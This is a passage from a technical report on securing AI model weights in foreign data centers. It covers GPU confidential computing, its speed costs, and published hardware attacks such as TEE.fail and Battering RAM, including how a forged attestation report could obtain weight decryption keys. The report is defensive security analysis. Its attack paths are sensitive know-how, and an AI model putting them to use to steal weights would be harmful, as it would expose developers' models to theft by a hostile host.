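Published descriptions disagree on whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) write that the weights stay encrypted the whole time, including in GPU memory, but they measured speed and took the security guarantees as given. Yin and Wang write that the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) "is firewalled, not encrypted".

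Yin and Wang are right about the H100. Nvidia's engineers left its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted because it sits inside the same package as the GPU, where they considered it safe from common physical attack tools. These include interposers, which are placed between a processor and its memory to record the traffic.

Blackwell also appears to leave HBM unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain at length how the GPU encrypts data that enters or leaves it, but they describe no such method for HBM. Their passage on shutting down mentions keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may have caused some of the confusion. Yin and Wang found no sign of encryption in speed tests of local GPU work, although a fast enough encryption engine might not show up in such tests. A developer should assume that the weights in a Blackwell GPU's memory are in plaintext.

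It is unclear whether "every bus" in Vera Rubin includes the connection between the GPU and its HBM. Until Nvidia publishes a specific commitment, the safe assumption is that it doesn't.

Access control stops an attacker who uses software, because the firewall blocks the read. It doesn't stop someone who taps the wires between the GPU and its memory, because the weights cross those wires unencrypted. The attacker would first have to open the GPU package without breaking it. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so a model with 2 terabytes of weights needs at least seven B300s. The attacker would have to tap all of them, or tap one and wait for it to load different parts of the model.

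### What the independent study could test

Nvidia publishes little about how confidential mode works internally. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed it by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's drivers and one H100, and reported their findings to Nvidia.

The researchers first tested the firewall. The host can normally read the GPU's control registers, the small memory cells that hold its settings, through a 16-megabyte window. With confidential mode on, they read the entire window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads, and 99.78% of the reads returned zero. But 1,042 still returned values, and because Nvidia doesn't document what most registers do, the researchers couldn't tell whether any of these were dangerous.

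They also found leaks around the encrypted messages. The drivers encrypt the content of the commands that manage the GPU but leave their headers readable in shared memory, so the host can see when commands are sent and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The host can also infer the size of large transfers from how long they take. The signals confirming that the GPU has erased old data are also unprotected, so the host could tamper with them.

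None of this revealed any weights. However, weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's main software for programming GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. The team marked the security of that path as unknown. Their results are reassuring about the firewall and fairly reassuring about the control traffic, but the path the weights take, which is the most valuable one, remains largely unexamined.

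A developer relying on this system has to trust Nvidia to make the keys, sign the firmware and publish honest reference values. This suits a US company worried about a foreign host, because Nvidia is also American and the host can't simply order it to sign malicious firmware. The host's best chance is to find a flaw in the design or attack the hardware in its own building.

### What the protection costs

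Three benchmarks from 2026 measured how much speed Blackwell loses in confidential mode:

| Test | Setup | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 server, inference, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, inference, mostly default settings | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, inference, adapted software | About 1.5% or 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training at 16 bits | 10–12% |
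| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training partly at 8 bits | 20% |

Nvidia advertises performance of up to 98% of normal. It tested Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Only two of the fourteen throughput results reached that level, although the average loss was still small, at about 4%.

The much larger losses that Yin and Wang found come mainly from software. Matrix multiplication, the core of the work, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays came from moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU. On an ordinary system, a program can copy out one batch of results while the GPU starts on the next. In confidential mode, the copies queue for a few encrypted channels, and the CPU waits for them. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, normally tries to overlap copying with computing. Turning this off recovered 57%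 of the lost speed in one test. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, saw a similar pattern. With standard software, one B200 lost 34% to 39% of its speed on a small model. With patches that kept copying from holding up the computation, a larger model on one GPU typically lost about 1% or less. Asad and Grunseid attribute much of the slowdown to the encrypted commands that start each piece of work, but Yin and Wang tested that explanation and rejected it for their own setup. Either way, a developer with good engineers can run a finished model in confidential mode with little loss of speed.

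Of the three, only Asad and Grunseid measured training. With a 41-billion-parameter model split across eight GPUs, each training step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode and 13.95 seconds without it. With a model of about 43 billion parameters that activates only some of them for each token, confidential mode made steps 11% longer. Almost all of the slowdown came from encrypting NVLink traffic. The slowdown was worse when part of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, because the GPUs then spent a larger share of each step communicating.

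If the same loss held at a larger scale, a 90-day training run would take about 10 to 12 days longer. Many developers might accept that delay to protect a model worth billions of dollars. But results from eight GPUs in one machine are a poor guide to a cluster of thousands, where most of the difficulty is in the connections between machines.

### Why training is harder than inference

A single server is often enough for inference. Eight B300 GPUs have 2.3 terabytes of memory, just enough for a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, and developers often shrink finished models by storing each weight in fewer bits. Training the same model involves 14 terabytes of weights and optimizer state, which would take at least 49 of these GPUs to hold. In practice developers use thousands, because the run would otherwise take far too long.

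Each group of these GPUs processes its own share of the data and calculates gradients, which indicate how to change every weight. The groups then combine their gradients before they continue. Many training systems also split the weights among the GPUs, which send each other the missing pieces as needed. Someone intercepting traffic between servers could therefore collect the model without touching a GPU.

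Large clusters normally move this data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads and writes GPU memory without involving the CPU. Confidential mode blocks this. Asad and Grunseid describe how data for another server must instead go from the GPU to its own CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU, passing through the slow encrypted bounce buffers at both ends.

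Yin and Wang's measurements give an idea of the delay. A GPU responsible for a billion weights has about 2 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients to send. These reach the CPU in 0.035 seconds at a B300's normal 57 gigabytes per second, but take 0.17 seconds at the 12 gigabytes per second that a single process got in confidential mode. Both times cover only the first part of the transfer. Training programs usually hide such delays by sending gradients while the GPU keeps computing, but confidential mode disrupts this kind of overlap.

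Ready-made software can be much slower. When Yin and Wang switched NVLink off, Nvidia's communication library fell back to an ordinary network connection that ran at about 10 megabytes per second. At that speed, the same 2 gigabytes would take more than three minutes. The fallback was untuned, and good engineers could surely make it faster, but the result suggests that the standard tools aren't ready for this job.

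Checkpoints should not slow training much. If 1,000 GPUs share a 14-terabyte checkpoint, each sends out 14 gigabytes, which takes about 1.2 seconds at the slower rate. Keeping every copy secret is harder. The virtual machine has to encrypt each checkpoint before it reaches storage, and the key must be available again after every crash. Meta's Llama 3 run failed about eight times a day. After each failure, the replacement machines would have to pass attestation and receive their keys before thousands of GPUs could resume. If the key server is abroad and the connection drops, the whole cluster has to wait for the connection to return.

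Restarts also require loading a lot of data through the encrypted channel. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with vLLM's default method. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by writing a loader that used several encrypted channels at once. A training team would have to do similar engineering for its own, more complicated system.

The third difficulty is that training code changes often. An inference service may run the same software for weeks, so the developer can review it carefully and approve one fingerprint. Researchers may change training code several times a day during a run. Either someone approves every new version, or the approved software must be able to load code that nobody has reviewed. In the second case, attestation would still confirm that the machine is genuine, but a bribed engineer could add a few lines that send the weights elsewhere.

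Confidential mode also makes faults harder to find. Nvidia warns developers that the mode blocks tools such as Nsight Systems, which show what a GPU is doing from moment to moment. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual timing functions could report negative durations. The restrictions are deliberate, because precise timing can leak secrets. Nvidia offers a special mode that allows more debugging, and the attestation report shows when it is on. A team with thousands of expensive GPUs running at half speed will be tempted to use that mode or turn the protection off.

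Reinforcement learning is partly an exception. The machines that run the model on tasks are doing inference, so each server can form its own protected unit. These servers need new weights after every step, but the 260 gigabytes that the trainer sends in the FlashNext-RL system would load into eight GPUs in less than three seconds if each received its share at about 12 gigabytes per second. Protecting the machines that update the weights still involves all the problems of training.

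### Can anyone train across servers this way today?

On Hopper and Blackwell, confidential training is practical within one server, though only Blackwell encrypts the links between the GPUs. Training across servers is possible in principle if the virtual machines encrypt the network traffic themselves and send it through the CPUs, but this gives up the direct connection that large clusters rely on. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang tested networks between servers.

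The planned solution is a standard called TDISP, which would let a virtual machine check a GPU or network card and then admit it to the protected area. The devices could then exchange encrypted data directly, without bounce buffers. CPUs, GPUs, network cards and operating systems all have to support the standard. Nertney and Mandakolathur described TDISP in 2025 as an option for Blackwell with compatible CPUs. But Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes of a later Nvidia driver, report that both Hopper and Blackwell still depended on bounce buffers. Linux gained its first support for the necessary encryption and device checks in February 2026, with more to follow.

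With Vera Rubin, the protected unit is a whole rack, nine times the size of a Blackwell server. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly normal performance across the rack, but none of the three benchmarks covered this generation. A rack should be very useful for running the largest models, reinforcement learning attempts and fine-tuning.

It is still far too small for a frontier training run. VentureBeat gives the rack's top speed as 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 × 10^18 operations per second, for inference with 4-bit numbers. Suppose it could train at that speed without a pause. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned US export rule on weights, would take

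10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 2.8 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 320 days. Real training uses more precise numbers for much of the work and never reaches the top speed, so several years is more realistic. A developer would need many racks. They connect over InfiniBand or Ethernet, which are the ordinary networks of large data centers, and Nvidia's announced protection ends at the edge of the rack.

A company that trained a frontier model in Abu Dhabi today would therefore probably leave confidential mode off for the main training run. Anyone who gained full control of the servers could then read the weights. To prevent that, the company would have to rely on locks, the operator's staff and the software that limits administrators' access.

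### Google, Amazon and AMD

Nvidia's keys and firewalls can protect a model only on Nvidia's own chips, and some frontier developers train on other hardware. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

Google's main confidential offering for cloud customers uses Nvidia GPUs. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced new options for inference and fine-tuning and doesn't mention TPUs. Even when Google agreed to host part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, the two companies chose Blackwell GPUs with Intel's TDX. Google runs its own service, Private AI Compute, on TPUs in what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. That service protects the data of people who use a finished model, which is much easier than protecting a training run across a large cluster.

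Amazon builds its Trainium servers on a system called Nitro, which gives Amazon's staff no way to log in to the machines that run customers' work. This would help if a host government bribed or threatened an administrator, but it is not designed to protect against a host that takes the server apart.

Many Nvidia systems already use AMD CPUs, whose SEV-SNP feature can provide the protected virtual machine. AMD has also published a design, SEV-TIO, for bringing accelerators and other devices into the protected area. To protect a model, AMD's own AI chips would need their own versions of all the protections on Nvidia's GPUs, including the built-in key, the firewall around the memory and encryption between chips. A developer should ask about each of these separately, because the word "confidential" on a product page may refer only to the CPU.

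### Which physical attacks Nvidia leaves out

Nvidia's threat model, the list of attacks its confidential mode should withstand, has barely changed since 2023. It covers software attacks, attempts to break the encryption, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks". Nertney and Mandakolathur define the physical part as a promise that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". DDR is the ordinary memory attached to the CPU.

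Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service from its threat model. A host can always deny service by cutting the power or the network. This would interrupt training but wouldn't give the host the weights, because the session keys disappear when the GPU resets.

The first exclusion is far more serious for a data center abroad. Nvidia doesn't define "sophisticated" precisely, but Gu and colleagues give the example of opening a chip's package to probe its internal connections or its HBM, which they consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That risk would discourage a criminal with one stolen GPU, but a government can afford to ruin a few dozen GPUs while its engineers practice. The UAE's government agencies can now buy the GPUs from the United States without a license.

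Even Nvidia's promise about basic attacks depends partly on other companies. Intel and AMD are responsible for encrypting the DDR memory, and in 2025 the TEE.fail attack got past that encryption with a homemade interposer.

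## TEE.fail and other attacks by someone who holds the machine

Confidential computing only works if each CPU's signing key stays secret, because attestation reports rely on that key. In October 2025, researchers announced that they had extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel server with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. With the key, they could forge the reports that a distant developer would use to check whether a machine is safe.

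In the TEE.fail attack, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company called van Schaik used an interposer to record the traffic between a processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first attack of its kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

### Why repeated ciphertext leaks secrets

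A CPU in confidential mode encrypts the data it writes to memory, so an interposer should record only scrambled data. But Intel's and AMD's server chips use deterministic encryption, in which the result depends only on the key, the address and the data. As long as the key stays the same,

same address + same data = same ciphertext.

An observer can't decrypt the traffic but can notice repetition. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at a certain address, the observer sees two patterns there and needs to find out only once which one means "yes".

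Cryptographic software can leak its keys in much the same way. To sign a message, a program often works through its private key a few bits at a time, and each group of bits determines which entry it reads from a small table. An observer who knows what each encrypted entry looks like can reconstruct the key from the sequence of reads. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key after observing only one signature.

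Intel's older PC chips resisted this because their encryption also used a value that changed with every write. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel discontinued that version partly for performance reasons. It could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted server chips to protect up to a terabyte.

The method works only if the attacker can list the likely values in advance, which isn't possible for model weights. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, each holding eight 16-bit weights, and eight weights have too many possible combinations to list. A host that put an interposer on a server's memory would therefore see the 2 terabytes of weights only in encrypted form. It would do better to steal the attestation key and use it to get the developer to send the weights.

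### Forging a report from an up-to-date machine

Besides TDX, Intel has an older trusted execution environment (TEE) called SGX, which protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. Attestation for both depends on a small Intel-signed program that holds a certification key for the machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a server with a fifth-generation Xeon processor that had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". They could then sign an attestation report for any software on any computer, even outside a TEE.

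*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes. According to the essay, the researchers also forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at the highest level.

The result for AMD was narrower. The researchers recovered a program's signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 server. The server had a new feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software but not from a device attached to the wires. The researchers did not report extracting the AMD chip's own attestation key.

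### How the attack reaches the GPU

Before sending secrets to a machine with an Intel CPU, a developer checks a TDX report on the virtual machine and an Nvidia report on the GPU, as Asad and Grunseid describe. Chuang and colleagues got past both checks. They forged the TDX report with the stolen Intel key and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer, which worked because the GPU report wasn't tied to a particular virtual machine. They tested this on two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, that used Phala's dstack software for running programs in TDX. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

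Suppose a developer stores encrypted weights in Abu Dhabi and keeps the key in the United States. Its key server requests the two reports and sends the key if both pass its checks. If one report is forged and the other is borrowed from another machine, both still pass, and the key ends up in the ordinary memory of a machine the host controls. The host can then decrypt the whole model without opening a GPU.

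Tying the GPU's report to one virtual machine would stop an attacker from simply borrowing it for another. It would help much less if the attacker could still forge the CPU's report.

TEE.fail did not read weights out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The researchers attached the interposer to the CPU's replaceable memory modules, but HBM sits inside the GPU's package. If an honest virtual machine had already loaded a model onto a GPU, the GPU's firewall would still protect the weights there. An attacker might try to recover the secrets that the virtual machine shares with the GPU, but the researchers did not report doing this.

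The risk from forged reports is therefore highest when a machine asks for keys, which in a large training run happens after every failure.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on older DDR4 memory came out a month before TEE.fail:

| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
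| Battering RAM, September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Readable SGX memory, false AMD attestation |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, a program's signing keys on AMD |

WireTap also came from Georgia Tech and Purdue and used the same principle as TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap's interposer as passive, meaning that it observed signals without altering them.

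Battering RAM's interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can move encrypted data to a place where the processor will decrypt it for them. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that this works because the processor doesn't check whether the encrypted data is intact and current. On Intel's SGX, the attacker could read and change any protected memory. Unlike TEE.fail, the attack doesn't require guessing likely values first, so in principle it would also work on weights.

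The researchers, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, had already shown a simpler version, BadRAM, in 2024 with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The new interposer gets around those fixes by behaving normally while the machine starts and runs its checks.

Battering RAM is the more powerful technique, but TEE.fail is more relevant to new AI data centers because it works on DDR5 memory. Every Intel server chip with TDX uses DDR5, and many confidential GPU servers use these chips.

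### Later attacks, including one on a GPU

Some later attacks don't need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. AMD derives a different signing key from this secret for each firmware version, so an update should make any key stolen before it useless. But an attacker who has the root secret can derive the new keys too.

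Another attack on AMD, called Fabricked, uses malicious motherboard firmware. The firmware is supposed to lock the settings that route memory traffic, but the attack leaves them unlocked. According to Tom's Hardware, the host can then read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so it is meant to cover this attack. A host government that controls a server's firmware could use the attack without soldering anything to the hardware.

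In March 2026, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies announced that they had extracted an important SGX key from an Intel Gemini Lake system. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked its latest fixes and recommended settings. This attack is less serious than TEE.fail, which worked on a fully updated machine, because a developer can refuse to send keys to outdated ones.

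*GPUBreach* (2026) attacked the GPU itself using Rowhammer, a fault in which rapid, repeated access to some memory cells changes bits in neighboring ones. This let a malicious program on a desktop or workstation GPU read and write any of the GPU's memory. The program then stole another program's private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

Stealing the key was hard because it stayed in memory for less than a millisecond, while copying the whole memory took more than 10 seconds. Weights stay in memory for hours or weeks, and at the same speed an attacker could copy the 288 gigabytes in a B300 in a little over a minute.

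It is unclear whether the attack would work on a data-center GPU with HBM and confidential mode. The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU, which a developer with sole use of the machine can usually prevent. Still, the attack is a reason not to rely solely on the firewall around GPU memory.

### What Intel, AMD and Nvidia replied

Intel and AMD both replied that their products don't promise protection against attacks like TEE.fail. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledged that the research extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the newer Xeon 6, but kept its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. It had given the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

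A company may still fix a flaw when it considers the attack out of scope. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another attack that required physical access, this time on the security processor inside its chips. AMD considered the attack outside its threat model but had already released firmware fixes for several generations of EPYC processors. AMD could fix that flaw with an update, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in its existing CPUs.

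Nvidia learned of TEE.fail in June 2025. It acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a public statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Nvidia's promise about interposers on DDR memory depends on Intel and AMD, and both exclude the attack from their own promises, so no chipmaker fully backs the customer's guarantee.

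### Does "out of scope" make sense when the attacker owns the building?

For most customers, the data center's physical security is enough protection against these attacks. A bank that rents a server from Google mainly worries about hackers and dishonest administrators. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centers, so a stranger with an interposer is unlikely to get in. Chuang and colleagues say that users must make sure they trust their cloud provider.

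This advice is useless to a developer worried about the host government. The TEE.fail equipment would fit the budget of even amateurs, RAND's lowest class of attacker, though most amateurs would lack the skill. A state laboratory could develop that skill by practicing on its own servers for months.

The Ritual essay quotes a more modest case for confidential computing from Dionna Glaze, who worked on it at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trusted parties. In Glaze's view, the purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", and a cloud company also has a strong business reason not to steal, since one whistleblower could ruin it.

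That seems right about a landlord who receives a court order and has no electronics laboratory, but it is less convincing for the state itself. The essay points out that the business argument depends on a particular legal system, and a potential whistleblower in an authoritarian country may have to choose between silence and prison.

The essay also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for the CPUs they sell, in which case the US government might obtain them with a secret order. The host government can't easily give orders to either company, but a physical attack would give it similar power over any machine it can reach.

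### How many machines the host would have to attack

The host government might need to compromise only one machine, which might not be in the developer's data center. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel CPU, the host can buy a server, extract its key in a government laboratory and forge attestation reports there. It would still have to make its request to the key server look as if it came from the developer's data center, and control of the local network would help.

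For inference, one false server could be enough to get the whole model. Training spreads the model over many more machines, but in systems where GPUs send each other the parts of the model they lack, a false server that did its share of the work properly could copy the parts it received until it had the whole model.

Chuang and colleagues also showed the danger of using the same key on every machine. Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, gave every validating machine the same master key. The researchers broke into one machine's protected memory and could then obtain the key to the whole network.

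A developer can limit the damage from a stolen key by encrypting each server's part of a checkpoint with a separate key. In a cluster of 1,000 GPUs with eight to a server, one stolen key would unlock about 112 gigabytes of a 14-terabyte checkpoint, or less than 1%. Separate keys wouldn't help against a false server that receives weights during training.

The developer's best immediate defense is to accept reports only from specific CPUs. If a government laboratory signed a report with a key from another chip, the report would contain that chip's identifier, and the developer would reject it. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let the owner of a machine sign a certificate for the machine's unique identifier. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm chips, and adds only about 5 milliseconds to a check on Intel hardware. AMD has its own system, but mainly for cloud providers.

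A US developer should do this, ideally by recording every CPU before it leaves the United States. The host would then have to attack a machine that the developer actually uses. But Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, and makes the organization responsible for keeping them away. Microsoft could certify that a CPU in Abu Dhabi belonged to Microsoft, but the certificate would not show whether someone had recently been alone with it. A check on the machine's location would have the same weakness, because the host could attack the machine without moving it.

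### Would anyone notice?

KU Leuven says that someone with brief access to a motherboard could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and gives data-center maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples. The Ritual essay calls interposer attacks "loud" because someone has to get the equipment past the guards, install it on a live system and recover the data. Several people would know, and one might talk.

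The device may leave no record in the server's logs, but the people involved would know about the attack and could talk. At a Google site in the United States, that risk is a serious deterrent. It is a much weaker one if the guards work for the host's security services or for a landlord that the ruling family controls.

The operator's staff are a bigger obstacle. TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as access to its memory. Microsoft operates the machines at its UAE sites, so the state would need an administrator's help, a hacked account or a way to replace the software. It would also have to take a server offline to fit the interposer, but one outage wouldn't look suspicious in a cluster where something breaks several times a day.

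A developer could treat every unexplained outage as a possible attack and refuse to give a server new keys until its own staff had inspected the machine. This would be expensive and leave GPUs idle, but it would turn a quick and cheap attack into one that risks discovery. The inspectors would need to arrive before anyone could remove the interposer, which the attacker no longer needs after obtaining the attestation key.

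If a key is stolen from an Intel system, a factory reset will give the machine a new identifier. This invalidates the old certificate, so reports forged under the old identity fail the developer's check. Regular resets would limit how long a stolen key was useful, provided that someone the developer trusts performs them and signs the new certificates. Resets can't recover weights that the host has already copied.

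### Can the chipmakers fix it?

The lasting fix for TEE.fail is a new server CPU that encrypts data differently on every write, as Intel's older PC chips did. To stop Battering RAM as well, the CPU would have to detect when someone has substituted old data or data from elsewhere. Doing this for a terabyte of memory without slowing the server too much is hard, and Chuang and colleagues call for more research on it. In September 2026, Sakurai still thought waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic.

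A case that erases the keys when someone opens it could protect existing chips, but such designs for AI servers are still in development. A developer that fills a foreign data center with current servers will be vulnerable to these physical attacks until it replaces those servers, which may take years.

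## Gemini on customers' premises and the encrypted storage of weights

Google already puts closed weights in buildings that other people control. Since August 2025 it has sold its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs on servers at the customer's site. Some of those servers have no outside connection, so a customer who wanted to steal the model could work on the machine in private for months. The servers are used only to run trained models, but the arrangement shows how far Google trusts encryption and tamper sensors to protect weights from someone who owns the building.

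### The servers and who buys them

*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of the product. The air-gapped version, which has no outside network connection, runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software.

The air-gapped version of Gemini went on general sale on August 27, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google named the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, the cloud company Liquid C2 and three Singaporean agencies as early customers. One of the agencies, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, belongs to Singapore's defense ministry, and another, HTX, develops technology for the police and other internal security services. Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* lists all three among the first users of the fully disconnected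 version. These agencies are part of the host state, so Google must trust Singapore, the hardware or both.

Google is also targeting the US government as a customer. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that the air-gapped product was authorized for Secret and Top Secret work. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Google was offering defense and intelligence agencies Gemini 3.5 Flash on air-gapped servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs.

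Google publishes more detail about the connected version. Google Cloud's *How it works* specifies a single Dell server with two Intel Xeon CPUs, 2 terabytes of DDR5 memory and eight Hopper-generation Nvidia H200 GPUs. The server weighs 113 kilograms and draws up to 11 kilowatts, according to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*. The customer buys and maintains it, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Google offers this version only for testing and only in a limited set of countries, including Australia, Belgium and Canada, according to Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API*.

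Google's product pages for both versions name Flash models, the smaller and faster line of the Gemini family. Losing a Flash model's weights would presumably hurt Google less than losing those of its largest model, so these sales are weaker evidence of Google's confidence in the protection than sales of its largest model would be.

### Does the model exist only in memory?

In April 2026 the San Diego cloud company Cirrascale (2026) announced that it would offer Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, in both connected and air-gapped form. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, made the strongest security claims in an interview for VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). He said that the model stays entirely in volatile memory, which loses its contents without electricity: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone."

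Driggers sells the product and didn't design it. Google's specification for the connected server includes six 15.36-terabyte drives, about 92 terabytes in total, to store data for the virtual machines that run Gemini. Google doesn't say in the specification whether that data includes the model.

Driggers may mean that *readable* weights exist only in memory and that the drives hold an encrypted copy. Otherwise the server would lose the model in every power cut, and a disconnected server couldn't download it again. Driggers also said that when the most cautious customers get a new version of Gemini, someone wipes and removes the old server, and a new one arrives with the new model. Unless the new server travels with its power on, either the model is on a drive during the journey or a technician loads it on arrival.

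If an encrypted copy of the weights exists, the location of its key matters more than the volatile memory. According to Google Cloud's *Security best practices*, a security chip inside the connected hardware generates and stores the keys for all the data on that hardware. Google may well protect Gemini with a separate key, but if it doesn't, the encrypted weights and their key are in the same hardware.

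Volatile memory protects the weights from a thief who unplugs the server and carries it off, but not from one who leaves it running. Dell, which makes the server, promises that models remain encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". This protects the weights in transit, but they are readable once they reach GPU memory, as *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes.

### What happens when someone opens the case

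According to Driggers, any violation of confidential computing switches the machine off and leaves a permanent marker. The machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Google's connected hardware also has a sensor that immediately alerts the customer and Google if someone opens the case. At a disconnected site the alert can't reach Google, so it is of little use if the customer opened the case.

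It is also unclear which kinds of tampering trigger the shutdown. A state could practice on identical Dell servers until it found a way past the sensors.

The connected version has a stronger safeguard. The server must keep proving its state to Google through attestation, and if it loses its connection for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the connection is restored. This limits how long a thief could work on a running machine after disconnecting it.

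This safeguard depends on attestation reports being genuine, and the server uses the kind of hardware that TEE.fail defeated. Its CPUs are fifth-generation Xeons with DDR5 memory, and its reports rely on Intel's SGX. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack on a Gemini server. Customers must give Google the server's identifying details before installation, so Google can presumably reject reports from any other machine, but this check wouldn't prevent an attack on the registered server, which the customer has on site. VentureBeat's conclusion that even physical possession gives no access to the model goes well beyond what Intel and Nvidia promise.

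Google also relies on contracts. The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers to restrict access to a few designated people, keep the hardware in secured rooms, track storage media, report breaches and delete the models when the contract ends. These duties help against careless customers, but a dishonest customer would break them in secret.

Under the same terms, Google offers its generative models only in air-gapped deployments that it operates itself, which is a more practical protection. Nobody can operate a disconnected system remotely, so Google's employees or contractors presumably work on site. They might notice things a sensor could miss, such as an unexplained outage or a moved server.

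### How a key reaches the weights

The fullest public design for running a closed model on someone else's hardware is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the network and the drives.

The design normally uses two layers of keys. The developer encrypts the weights with a random data key, then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key:

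encrypted weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)

wrapped key = Encrypt(master key, data key)

The encrypted weights and the wrapped key can be stored together on an ordinary drive. The master key usually stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request but doesn't release them. With two layers of encryption, the HSM only has to process a 32-byte data key instead of 2 terabytes of weights, and the developer can replace the master key by rewrapping the data key.

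When a server needs the model, the process, known as key release, goes like this:

1. A small loader program starts inside the TEE and copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped key. It contains no secrets, so every party can inspect its code.
2. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and gets a signed attestation report that includes the public one.
3. It sends the report and the wrapped key to the developer's key service.
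4. The service checks that the report comes from a genuine chip running approved software.
5. The HSM unwraps the data key. The service encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The loader opens it with the private key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted channel.

The host can carry all these messages without learning the data key. It can't substitute its own public key in the second step, because that would invalidate the signature on the report. But after the last step, both the data key and the readable weights are at the site. The developer can refuse the next request but can't take back the key it has already sent.

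Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their paper to inference, leave out the connections between GPUs and warn that insecure backups may defeat the whole system. An attacker can get the data key by forging attestation reports, or by running an old version of the loader with a known flaw if the developer forgot to withdraw its approval. Anyone who can change the rules for key release can, in effect, decrypt the model, so an administrator's account is about as valuable as the master key.

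### Where the master key should be

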